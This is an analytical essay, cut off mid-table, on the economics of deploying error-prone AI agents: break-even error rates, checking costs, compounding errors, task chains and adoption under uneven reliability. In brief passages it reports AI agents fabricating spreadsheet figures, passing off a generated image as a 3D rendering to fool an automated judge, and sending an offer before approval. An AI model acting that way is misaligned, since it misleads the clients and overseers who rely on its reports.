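break-even e = (H − A − C + h × L) ÷ (m × L + (1 − m) × R)

Two invented tasks show how far apart break-even rates can be.

| | Expert analysis | Customer refund |
|---|---|---|
| Human cost (H) | $800 | $4 |
| Agent cost (A) | $5 | $0.10 |
| Checking cost (C) | $100 | No check |
| Agent error rate (e) | 20% | 3% |
| Share of errors missed (m) | 10% | 100% |
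| Human error rate (h) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Loss per error (L) | $5,000 | $200 |
| Cost of redoing the work (R) | $800 | None redone |
| Gain per task | About $701 | −$1.10 |
| Break-even error rate | About 77% | 2.45% |

On the analysis, the agent saves the firm $695 after the cost of the check. Errors remain in 2% of the checked analyses, compared with 5% of the expert's, and that reduction is worth another $150 per analysis. An expert has to redo 18% of the analyses, which adds an average of $144 to the cost of each one, so the firm's net gain is $701 per analysis. On the refund, the agent saves $3.90 but makes 2.5 more mistakes per hundred than the clerk. At $200 each, the extra mistakes cost an average of $5 per refund, so the firm loses an average of $1.10 on each refund the agent handles.

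The agent is almost seven times as error-prone on the analysis as on the refund, but it is still worth using for the analysis, mainly because it saves much more there. An error that gets through on an analysis costs about six times what the agent saves, before the cost of checking, compared with about 51 times on a refund. The clerk is also very good at refunds, which makes the agent harder to justify for them.

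The check matters just as much, because without it the gain on the analysis would be only $45 and the break-even error rate would drop to just under 21%. A $100 check is easily affordable on an $800 task but not on a $4 one.

Agents can still save money on routine work if checking their output is cheap enough. If someone could check a refund for $1 and catch 90% of the errors, the loss of $1.10 would become a gain of $3.19. A clerk probably can't review a refund that cheaply, since reading the customer's complaint is most of the job, but a program that compares the refund with the original order might. The cost of checking the work relative to the cost of doing it is a better guide to whether an agent is worth using than how hard the work is.

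The analysis example also slightly overstates the agent's advantage, because it compares the agent's checked work with the experts' unchecked work. Reviewing the experts' work in the same way would be worthwhile at these prices, and would make the agent's advantage $612.

### Retries, disasters and shortages

If an automatic test or an inexpensive review can identify a bad result, the firm can run the agent again before calling in a person. In the analysis example, one more attempt and one more check cost $105. If the second attempt fails independently of the first, the retry raises the gain from $701 to about $782. If the agent always fails on the same analyses, the gain falls to about $606, because the retry adds cost and gives the checker another chance to miss a bad result. The benefit of retrying therefore depends on the same independence between attempts as pass@k.

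The same condition limits a related method, which runs a model repeatedly on each step of a task and takes a vote on the answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimated the cost of doing this for a puzzle of just over a million steps. Among the commercial models, the cheapest overall was one that fell between the model with the lowest price per word and the model with the fewest errors. These estimates are useful only if a model's errors differ enough from one run to the next, because voting can't correct a mistake that every run repeats.

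Rare but very expensive errors can eliminate most of the average gain from using an agent. Suppose that 3% of the agent's errors on the analysis cost $1 million each, while its other errors, and all of the expert's, still cost $5,000. The gain then falls from $701 to $104. The check would miss a $1 million error about once in 1,700 analyses, so a firm that tried the agent on 100 analyses would have a 94% chance of seeing none and would then conclude that it was saving about $700 per analysis. The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $10,000, which is reasonable for a large bank but not for a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $1 million.

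Staff shortages strengthen the case for using an agent. When no one is free, a worker's time is worth more than the wage, because doing the task by hand means delaying it or giving up other work. The refund agent becomes worth using once a clerk's time on a refund is worth more than $5.10. Checking the agent's analyses and redoing the faulty ones takes about 30% of the expert time needed to do them all by hand, so the same team could complete roughly three times as many.

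When a task isn't worth paying a person to do, an agent only has to be better than leaving it undone, so the human error rate doesn't matter. For example, a firm might leave its old contracts unread if a lawyer would charge $50 to check each one for overcharges and the average recovery is $30. Suppose an agent reads each contract for $1 but gets a fifth of them wrong, recovering nothing from those and causing $50 of trouble with each mistake. The firm still gains an average of $13 per contract.

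### Agents and people on the same tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes a very similar calculation with measured costs. It used 220 tasks that experienced professionals had built from their own work, such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. Other professionals in the same occupation compared the models' results with a human expert's without being told which was which. At median wages, a person's work on a task cost $361 on average, and reviewing a model's attempt cost $86.

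GPT-5's attempt alone was 474 times cheaper than the expert's work, but graders preferred it only 39% of the time. If a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the job by hand when it falls short, the whole process is 1.18 times cheaper than using no model, a saving of about 15%. If the professional tries the model repeatedly before doing the job by hand, the process is 1.63 times cheaper. With GPT-4o, an older model whose work graders preferred 12.5% of the time, trying once cost more than using no model.

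An attempt and its review cost just under $87, or 24% of the expert's $361, so trying a model breaks even if its work is good enough 24% of the time. It can fail on three tasks out of four and still save money, like the agent in the invented analysis. This is probably the clearest evidence that using an unreliable model on expensive work can be rational. But reviews and repairs used up most of GPT-5's price advantage, which shows how errors can turn a very cheap model into a so-so technology. The remaining savings are easier to reconcile with the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity.

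*GDPval* puts the models at a disadvantage by assuming that the expert starts again whenever the model's work loses, even though graders most often judged GPT-5's losing work acceptable but weaker. It also favors them by assuming that reviewers always recognize bad work, even though two human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. About 3% of GPT-5's failures would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis, and *GDPval* leaves out the cost of those. The models are from 2025, and a better win rate would improve the ratio considerably.

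The case for agents is weaker in freelance work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelancers with four agents on 16 tasks in areas like data analysis, writing and design. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. An open-source agent cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model it ran on, but the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. If those are percentage points, an unchecked agent that saves about $22 a task is worth using only if a failure costs the client less than roughly $45 to $70.

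Some of these failures would be hard to catch. One agent could not read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and delivered a tidy spreadsheet. An empty spreadsheet would have done the client less harm, because anyone would have noticed it.

The same study found that freelancers who used AI for a single step worked 24.3% faster, while those who used it for the whole task took 17.7% longer, partly because they had to check and debug the result. The evidence for the slowdown is weak because it comes from about three sessions. About a quarter of the 48 freelancers' sessions involved AI, and a quarter of those used it for the whole task.

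The Remote Labor Index uses larger freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. According to Scale AI, which helped develop it, the freelancers earned $143,991 for 240 projects, or about $600 each. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. A 15.8% chance of avoiding a $600 fee is worth about $95. The agent could spend up to $150 per project, so a client who spent the full amount each time would lose money on average, even if checking the work were free and caught every failure. But most projects used less than the full budget, and a client could choose the kinds of work agents do best, so some clients would still save money.

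The index also shows how cheap checks can fail. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of projects by the newer GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. GPT-5.5 had falsely presented a picture from an image generator as a rendering of its crude 3D model, and catching that requires opening the 3D model in the right software. A firm that relied on such a judge would think the agent had improved far more than it had.

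For routine work, the best evidence comes from customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in August 2024 in which the company randomly assigned 302 of 647 service workers to supervise an agent that handled standardized chats. These chats became 16.8% shorter, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem within a week. But customer ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale.

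The agent finished only 35% of its chats without a person. Those chats were 64.6% shorter than comparable ones that a worker handled alone. When a worker took over because a problem was beyond the agent's abilities, the chat lasted 19.1% longer than if a worker had handled it from the start. When the monitoring software called in a worker because the customer was already frustrated, the chat lasted 40.8% longer, and the customer was more likely to contact the company again. Repairing an agent's failure can therefore take longer than doing the job by hand, although the agent handled some of the extra minutes, which cost little in wages.

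Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended. Whether that was a good decision depends partly on what a lower rating costs the company, which the experiment did not measure.

In some comparisons, the person is less reliable than the agent. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated offices for a working day of everyday work such as updating schedules and sending emails. For 27 of the 100 tasks, professionals did the same workdays and were graded by the same standard. The average agent scored 26 percentage points higher than the professionals on technical requirements and 21 points higher on most requirements that involved other people. There was no clear difference on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. The professionals were at a disadvantage because they were new to the company and their clock ran at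 eight times normal speed. Experienced staff would surely do better.

The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 84% of the tasks on at least one of three workdays, but only 50% on all three. In two of its three runs as a television programming director, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. On one of those days it tried to withdraw the offer, but the email had already gone out. A check can stop an error like that only if it comes before the agent sends the email. Longer reasoning cut omissions of required actions by 30%, but cut forbidden actions by only 10%.

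Spending records show how firms respond to these prices, but they don't measure the quality of the work, so they can't show whether the firms chose well. Ramp (2026) reports that the customers that had relied most on freelancers spent only three cents on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. Across the wider group of firms, freelance marketplaces' share of spending fell by about half a percentage point between 2021 and 2025, while AI developers' share rose from zero to nearly 3%. Most of the new AI spending must therefore have paid for something other than replacing freelancers.

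### What the formula leaves out

Every term in the formula needs a number, and the loss per error is often the hardest to find. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) uses the word "judgment" for the effort of finding out what right and wrong actions are worth. A bank that is unsure about a card payment has to know how much it loses by approving a fraud and how much by turning away an honest customer, and it can't get either figure from better predictions.

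*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) attempts such an estimate for medical diagnosis. It multiplies the cost of a malpractice suit, about $500,000, by the chance that a wrong diagnosis leads to one, and arrives at about $1,000 per error. That implies one suit for every 500 errors. This is a sensible measure of what a clinic stands to pay, but it omits most of the harm to patients, which the clinic never pays for.

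Small mistakes in such an estimate can reverse a decision. The refund agent loses $1.10 per task if an error costs $200, but it makes $0.15 if an error costs $150. Few firms know the cost of a wrong refund that precisely.

An average error rate also doesn't show which tasks an agent gets wrong. *UtilityBench* (2026) tested 20 language models on questions where some mistakes were more serious than others and a model could decline to answer. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in usefulness. GPT-5.6 Sol answered more often, which helped when mistakes were minor but hurt when they were serious. Gemini 3.6 Flash was more cautious and avoided more of the serious mistakes. A firm choosing between two agents with the same error rate should prefer the one that fails on tasks where mistakes are minor, or at least the one that hands over tasks where they are serious.

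The same agent could be worth using for a novice but waste an expert's time. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) models workers who either do a task themselves or delegate it, and the effect on their output depends on their skill relative to the technology's. The formula also treats the share of errors missed as a fixed property of the check, but that share depends on whether the checker has a reason to look carefully.

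The agent's total gains across all its tasks also have to cover the cost of connecting it to the firm's systems, writing its instructions and testing it. Routine work can produce a larger total gain because there is more of it. A gain of $3.19 on each of 100,000 refunds comes to $319,000, while $701 on each of 50 analyses comes to about $35,000.

At Alibaba, some of the benefit came from chats the agent took no part in, so a manager who looked only at the agent's chats would have judged it too harshly. Workers who supervised the agent switched away from their own customers less often, and those customers gave slightly higher ratings. These chats made up 94% of the total. Across all chats, the experiment found no significant change in ratings.

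The largest simplification is considering a single task in isolation. Brand and Burnham point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the tasks in *GDPval* and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that an agent could take over a whole job. In an office, the $800 analysis may be used in a budget that several other people rely on. The $5,000 in the formula is the right cost for a wrong figure only if whoever chose that amount knew where the figure would be used next.

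## What happens when errors pass through a chain of tasks

A wrong figure in an analysis can pass into a budget, then into a hiring plan, and then into contracts that the firm can't easily cancel. Even if everyone after the analyst does flawless work, the firm will still hire the wrong number of people. The same can happen within a single long task, because an agent builds each step on the results of earlier ones.

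If a job succeeds only when every step does, and steps fail independently, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes an n-step job with probability p^n. This is the formula for pass^k with steps in place of attempts. At 99% per step, the agent completes a 10-step job about 90% of the time, a 69-step job half the time and a 200-step job 13% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes a 693-step job half the time, while the 99% agent would complete that job about once in a thousand tries. A small improvement in per-step reliability can therefore make a long job feasible.

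The arithmetic also helps explain why most respondents to the survey by Pan and colleagues limit their agents to ten steps or fewer. An agent that succeeds on 99% of steps would complete ten steps without an error about 90% of the time.

### A constant failure rate

Steps are awkward to count, because one person's step is another's five. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used time instead. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Every agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive element, and the half-life is METR's time horizon at 50% success. If h is that horizon and t the length of the task,

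chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To succeed 80% of the time, it needs tasks about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it needs tasks about a seventieth as long.

A constant failure rate was a good rough fit to METR's early results, but it predicts that the task length at which agents succeed 50% of the time is about three times the length at which they succeed 80% of the time, and the gap was usually wider. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put it at four to six times. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord gave up the constant rate after a reanalysis of METR's data. The reanalysis used a Weibull curve, in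 which a number k describes how the failure rate changes during a task. A k of 1 means the rate is constant, and a k below 1 means it falls. The k was about 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for people.

The two curves give very different answers for GPT-5, whose horizon at 50% was 2 hours 17 minutes:

| Required success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
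| 80% | 44 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 7 seconds |

METR's own figure for the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, much closer to what the curve with a falling failure rate predicts. On tasks longer than the 50% horizon, an agent with a falling failure rate would succeed more often than one with a constant rate. At four times that horizon, it would succeed 20% of the time, compared with 6% under a constant rate.

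The seven-second figure is too uncertain to plan around. Ord points out that METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. An employer who needs 99% success can't get a usable number from any of these curves.

### Recovery, clusters and hard steps

Steps in real work depend on each other, sometimes in ways that help the agent. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 99.5%, and its chance of completing the 69-step job rises from 50% to 71%. METR's 2025 paper found that newer agents were markedly better at adapting after a mistake than GPT-4, which tended to repeat the failed action. People may be better still. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and on more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, whereas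 a constant failure rate would have put the 12-hour figure below 1%. Ord suggests that people may be good at correcting earlier slips, although a mixture of stronger and weaker workers would produce the same pattern.

Errors also cluster. An agent that misreads its instructions may get five steps wrong for that one reason, but it spoils only one job. If the 99% agent's errors always came in batches of five, about 87% of its 69-step jobs would contain no errors, even though its average error rate per step would be the same.

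Differences in difficulty are the hardest to separate from the rest. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of a firm's jobs and 95% on the other half. It completes 79% of 10-step jobs. A manager who assumed one constant error rate would then expect it to complete 10% of 100-step jobs, but it completes 46%, nearly all of them from the easier half. The agent appears to make fewer errors per step as jobs get longer, although its error rate stays constant within each job.

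Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem affects the evidence for Ord's revised view. When an agent's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, as GPT-5's is, METR's type of curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. Zhao cites a finding that 83% of sets of repeated runs in METR's data ended the same way every time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Much of the failure is therefore due to the particular task rather than to chance in each run.

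Zhao also found that two models did worse on the opening steps of a long task than on the same steps alone. The tasks were chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. When the chain had 24 steps, it got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps opened a 48-step chain, it got them all right in 573. For gpt-oss-20b, doubling the chain from 48 steps to 96 cut success on the first 48 by 31 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b.

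In these experiments p^n overestimated the success rate, because p fell as n grew. The experiments used small models doing artificial sums, and the best agents of late 2026 may decline less. But if the same effect occurs in office work, a firm could get better results on the same steps by assigning them in shorter pieces, though the extra handovers would also cost money.

### When qualities multiply

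So far a job has been either right or wrong. In much work a poor step lowers the value of the result without ruining it, and the economist Michael Kremer described this case in 1993 with the O-ring production function. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Leaving out capital, Kremer's function is

output = n × B × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here n is the number of tasks, with one worker on each, and B is output per worker when everyone works perfectly. Each q is the share of the product's value that remains after one worker's task. Benzell and Myers use the same structure, multiplying workers' outputs to get a firm's output. Tasks like these are quality complements, because poor work on one lowers the value of all the others.

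The loss from a weak task then depends on the value of the whole product. Suppose a firm saves $700 by giving an analysis to an agent, and the quality of that analysis drops from 95% to 90%. The firm loses about 5.3% of the product's value, which is more than it saved if the product is worth over about $13,300. A manager who looks only at the analysis will therefore underestimate the loss per error in the single-task formula.

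A careful firm also loses more value than a careless one when quality drops on a single task. If the rest of the work preserves 95% of a product's potential value, a five-point drop in quality on one task removes 4.75% of that potential value. If the rest preserves only half, the same drop removes 2.5%. Other things being equal, unreliable agents should therefore appeal most to firms whose work is already poor.

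The same multiplication can favor automation when workers can shift their time between tasks. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better, and the multiplication applies that improvement to the whole product.

In an invented example, a worker has six hours for three tasks, spends two hours on each, and does them all at 80% quality. An agent would do either of the first two at 75%, so if the firm compares them task by task, it should keep the worker on all three.

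| Arrangement | Calculation | Quality of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Worker does all three tasks | 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 | 51% |
| Agent does one, and a third hour on each of the others raises them to 90% | 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.90 | 61% |
| Agent does one, but a third hour makes no difference | 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.80 | 48% |
| Agent does two, and six hours on the last task raises it to 98% | 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.98 | 55% |

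If an extra hour on a remaining task improves the worker's output, the firm gains by handing one task to the agent, even though the agent does it worse than the worker. If an extra hour makes no difference but four extra hours do, handing over one task lowers quality, while handing over two raises it. A firm that tried the agent on one task at a time would reject it twice and never discover that handing over both works better. Gans and Goldfarb show more generally that firms can go from automating no tasks to automating several at once, even when machines improve gradually. They also find that workers' pay can rise under partial automation, because the tasks left to people become more valuable.

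All of this depends on the worker keeping the freed time. A firm that gives one task to a machine and cuts the worker's day to four hours saves two hours' pay but ends up at 48%, with a worse product. Each machine in the model also has a known quality, and an agent that does excellent work one day and poor work the next is harder to plan around.

### Why an agent may get a step that a person does better

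Avoiding handovers between agents and people gives firms another reason to use agents for steps that agents do poorly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or an AI can do it and a person can check each attempt until the result is right. The firm can also have the AI do several steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain, and have a person check only the final output. A chain is more likely to fail than any single step in it, but each attempt needs only one check.

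Their main example has three steps. The costs are in units of a worker's time, and the AI's own running cost is zero.

| Step | By hand | One prompt and check | AI success rate | Expected cost with AI alone on the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

A person costs less than the AI on the first two steps, and the AI costs less on the third. Giving each step to whichever costs less brings the total to 35.4 units (25 + 6 + 4.4). If the AI does all three steps, an attempt succeeds only 26% of the time (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), so the worker has to make about four attempts on average. But each attempt costs only the 4 units it takes to check the last step, so the total is 15.6 units, less than half as much, even though the AI fails the second step 70% of the time.

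The AI does the second step because of where that step falls in the chain. If a person did it, someone would first have to check the first step's output or do that step by hand, and either would cost at least 25.

An agent that processes expense claims might read receipts and draft payments well but often choose the wrong accounting code in between. A clerk would choose codes better, but would have to open each claim, understand it and pass it back. To avoid this extra work, the firm may reasonably let the agent choose the code and have someone check only the finished payment. To outsiders, this looks like misplaced trust in the agent's accounting.

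The order of the steps can matter as much as their number. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the easier and harder steps alternate, the firm does best to use no AI. When the two easier steps are next to each other, chaining them lowers the total cost from 28 to about 24. Adoption can also jump when the technology improves only slightly. In a two-step example, the firm uses AI on only the easier step until AI quality reaches about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. Above that level, it uses AI for both steps.

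The model favors AI by assuming that a check of the final output catches a mistake made anywhere in the chain and takes no longer for a long chain than for a single step. If a reviewer had to trace the work back through all three steps, and this took more than about 9 units instead of 4, the chain's total would exceed the 35.4. Retrying also works only if the AI doesn't make the same mistake every time. The model leaves out cases like the botched experiment at Epoch AI, where someone who read only the agent's final report could easily have accepted its false finding.

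Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in data on real work. They combined a US government list of the tasks in each occupation with Anthropic's records of the tasks people bring to its chatbot, Claude. The government list doesn't give the order of tasks, so a language model supplied it. A task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task next to it was too, even after accounting for differences between occupations or between types of task. For comparison, AI carried out about 13% of all the listed tasks.

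The prediction about scattered steps had less support. Among occupations, the link between scattered AI-suitable steps and lower use of AI was too weak to distinguish from zero, though it was clear in a separate catalogue of business processes, where practitioners had recorded the order of the steps. The average chain was only 1.45 steps long, so most AI use involved a single step. These findings are associations drawn from chatbot conversations, so they don't show that firms give agents steps they do poorly to avoid handovers. The mechanism is plausible, and it should matter more for agents, which can run through many steps without stopping.

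### More code, but few more releases

Software development is the best place to see whether gains at one step reach the end of a chain, because developers leave a record at nearly every stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier.

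| Tools adopted | Commits (recorded changes to code) | Releases (finished versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | +36% to +40% | +10% |
| All tools up to agents that work alongside the developer | About +140% | About +30% |
| All tools, including agents that work on their own | About +180% | Not estimated separately |

The 180% and 30% figures cover different sets of tools, though people often compare them. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because those agents cannot release software directly. The gains shrink just as clearly within a single kind of tool. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests (proposed changes ready for others to review) by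 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the pattern to weak links. People still review changes and decide when a product is ready, and more code does little good if it waits for them. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If code (C) and human effort (H) both start at 1 and have equal weight, that elasticity gives

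output = (½ × C^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are a simplification, but output has a ceiling whenever human effort has a weight above zero.

The study is better evidence for bottlenecks than for compounding errors. It measured how much developers produced, but could measure quality only indirectly, through how people used the resulting apps. Slow human stages would hold back releases even if the AI's code were perfect. Some of the extra commits may also have been work that no one needed. New apps became more common in three of the four app marketplaces the researchers tracked, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. Public code and app stores also leave out the software that companies write for their own use.

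Even so, 30% more releases is a large gain, and a firm that pays little for its coding tools could be right to keep them. But it may measure the wrong stage. A manager who counts commits will put the tools' value several times higher than a manager who counts releases, and will be more willing to put up with their mistakes.

### Telephone switching and loosely connected work

Some chains of tasks have delayed automation for decades. Mechanical telephone switching was invented in 1889, but AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, installed its first dial telephones only in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) examines why the change took so long even though AT&T had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and knew by the 1900s that manual switching was reaching its limits.

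Replacing the operators was difficult because the company had built its prices, billing, accounting, equipment and customer relations around people who connected calls by hand. It had to adapt both the machines and the business to fit each other. Even then, mechanical switching paid off only in large markets, where the number of possible connections had overwhelmed the operators. Small exchanges kept their operators until the technology improved or the towns grew. When a city did switch over, the local telephone workforce lost operators but gained engineers, mechanics, managers and service inspectors.

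Agents have spread much faster, partly because a firm can often add one without rebuilding anything. A developer can start using a coding agent while the billing department works as before. But somewhat like AT&T, most organizations that were scaling agents in McKinsey's survey had not spread them very far. Fitting agents into all the work connected to a task takes longer than starting one on the task itself.

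How tightly an organization's decisions depend on each other should therefore affect where it adopts AI. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, model a firm that makes two decisions, such as what to recommend to a customer and what to keep in stock:

value = m × (α × D₁ + γ × D₂) + (1 − m) × β × D₁ × D₂

D₁ is 1 if the first decision is right and 0 if it is wrong, and D₂ is 1 if the second decision fits the first. The Greek letters are the amounts at stake, and β is larger than α and γ combined. The number m measures how modular the firm is, meaning how much value each decision has on its own. At m = 1 the two values add up, so one bad decision doesn't reduce the value of the other. One bad decision makes the other worthless at m = 0, because the values multiply, as in Kremer's function.

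Agrawal and colleagues contrast Amazon with Stitch Fix, a company that chooses clothes for customers and ships them. An Amazon customer may buy a product that isn't the best match because it is in stock. When a Stitch Fix customer returns a shirt, the company has bought, stored and shipped it for nothing. A poor recommendation therefore costs Stitch Fix more than it costs Amazon, even if both companies' systems make the same number of them.

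In the model, modular firms gain more from AI than tightly connected ones as long as communication within the organization stays the same. The AI predicts perfectly, but it varies its choices, so the person making the second decision can no longer guess the first. An unreliable agent adds mistakes to that variation, which should make modular work even more attractive. But if the two decision-makers can tell each other what they have chosen, the tightly connected firm gains more. AT&T had to make changes of that kind throughout its business before it could replace its operators.

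## How organizations judge an agent before they rely on it

Whether an agent is worth using depends on its error rate on the organization's own work, which buyers seldom know before they commit. They usually have a benchmark score, which is an average over someone else's tasks, and a demonstration on tasks the seller picked. Even a genuine demonstration can mislead, because the seller can run the agent several times and show only a successful run. That run is also a poor guide to how the agent will do on similar tasks, because an agent that succeeds at one task may fail at another that looks much like it.

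### The bridge and the adoption rule

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats adoption as an information problem. Users care whether a system will get their next task right, but they see only its overall quality. Gans compares the system to a bridge whose pylons are tasks it can answer correctly. For tasks between pylons, it has to estimate from the nearest ones, and its estimates are less reliable across wider gaps, just as planks sag more on longer spans.

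Suppose a bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. A walker covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). If safety requires an average below 6 metres, the engineer would approve a bridge that the walker should refuse to cross. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why people who arrive at a bus stop at random tend to wait longer than half the average interval between buses.

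The full model places tasks along a line on which neighboring tasks have related answers. Knowledge points, the equivalent of pylons, lie at random with an average density of λ per unit of distance. The average gap between them is 1/λ, but a task picked at random falls in a gap that averages 2/λ, because long gaps contain more tasks. Within a gap, the expected squared error averages one-sixth of the gap's length, so across all tasks it averages 1/(3λ). The gain from using the system on a task is

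gain = 1 − (expected squared error ÷ q)

A perfect answer has a gain of 1, and not using the system has a gain of 0. The user's tolerance for error is q, which is the extra value of a correct answer over not using the system, divided by the cost of each unit of error. A company would have a high q for brainstorming slogans and a low q for calculating drug doses. Users who can't tell reliable tasks from unreliable ones have to rely on the system for everything or for nothing. Relying on it for everything, which Gans calls blind adoption, is worthwhile on average if

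q ≥ 1/(3λ)

No manager can look up λ for a product, so the rule is more useful for showing what happens when a buyer relies on the wrong average. A benchmark that tests every gap once, regardless of its length, gives an average error of 1/(6λ), half of what users experience. An organization that trusts this benchmark will adopt the system whenever q is at least 1/(6λ). But if q is also below 1/(3λ), people who use the system blindly will be worse off on average.

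Gans expects a typical sequence in such cases. Managers see strong scores and order staff to use the system, failures follow, and staff quietly restrict it to uses they consider safe. Staff may also delegate too much, because it saves them effort while the organization bears the consequences of the errors. Fortune reports that in a ManpowerGroup survey of nearly 14,000 workers in 19 countries, regular use of AI rose 13% in 2025 while confidence in its usefulness fell 18%. This is some evidence of disappointment and fits Gans's model, but exaggerated promises could have had the same effect even if nobody misread a benchmark.

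### Why bigger models stay uneven

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres. The average length of the span the walker is on falls from 6.8 to 3.4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. In the full model, doubling λ also halves the average error, but the gaps vary just as much relative to their average length. Users therefore meet fewer errors, but the remaining errors are just as concentrated in the gaps.

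Spreading the existing knowledge points evenly would also halve the average error. A developer who can add only one point helps users most by putting it in the middle of the longest gap. But on a benchmark that weights all gaps equally, a new point raises the score by the same amount wherever it is placed, so a developer trying to raise the score has little reason to start with the longest gap.

Knowing which tasks an AI agent handles reliably can be worth more than a moderate improvement in the agent. Users with this knowledge can give the agent only those tasks, even when adopting it blindly, for every task, would be a mistake. Suppose an agent has only half the knowledge points that blind adoption requires. By Gans's formulas, a blind user would lose as much on an average task as a perfect answer would gain. A user who knew the expected error on every task would give the agent about 35%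 of them and gain 18% of what perfect answers to all of them would be worth. This knowledge adds the most value when blind adoption exactly breaks even, where it is worth about 34% of the value of perfect answers.

Nobody has a complete map of where an agent is reliable, so users have to learn it by trying tasks and checking the results. Gans derives a limit on how quickly they can be sure of learning it. Learning can be fast in a narrow workflow with stable templates, such as processing one type of form, but it is slow in open-ended work, where users learn little about one task from doing another.

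Caution can slow learning further. If an insurer found an agent unreliable on complex claims and used it only for simple ones, it would get no new evidence about complex claims. It might never find out if the next version handled them well. Gans calls this an abstention trap. His model therefore predicts that organizations will refuse agents needlessly as well as over-adopt them. The same organization could do both at once, trusting an agent with tasks it does badly and withholding tasks it has learned to do well.

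### When the buyer's tasks differ from the benchmark's

The model assumes that tasks arrive evenly along the line, so the long gaps always come up more often in use than in the benchmark. But organizations specialize, and a firm may specialize in exactly what an agent does best. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026, National Bureau of Economic Research), the later version of the paper, allows for this specialization. In that version, losses in use exceed the benchmark loss exactly when the organization's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

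An invented example has three types of request, which a benchmark weights equally.

| Type of request | Agent's error rate | Share of benchmark | Share at firm A | Share at firm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refund | 2% | One-third | 70% | 10% |
| Partial refund | 10% | One-third | 20% | 20% |
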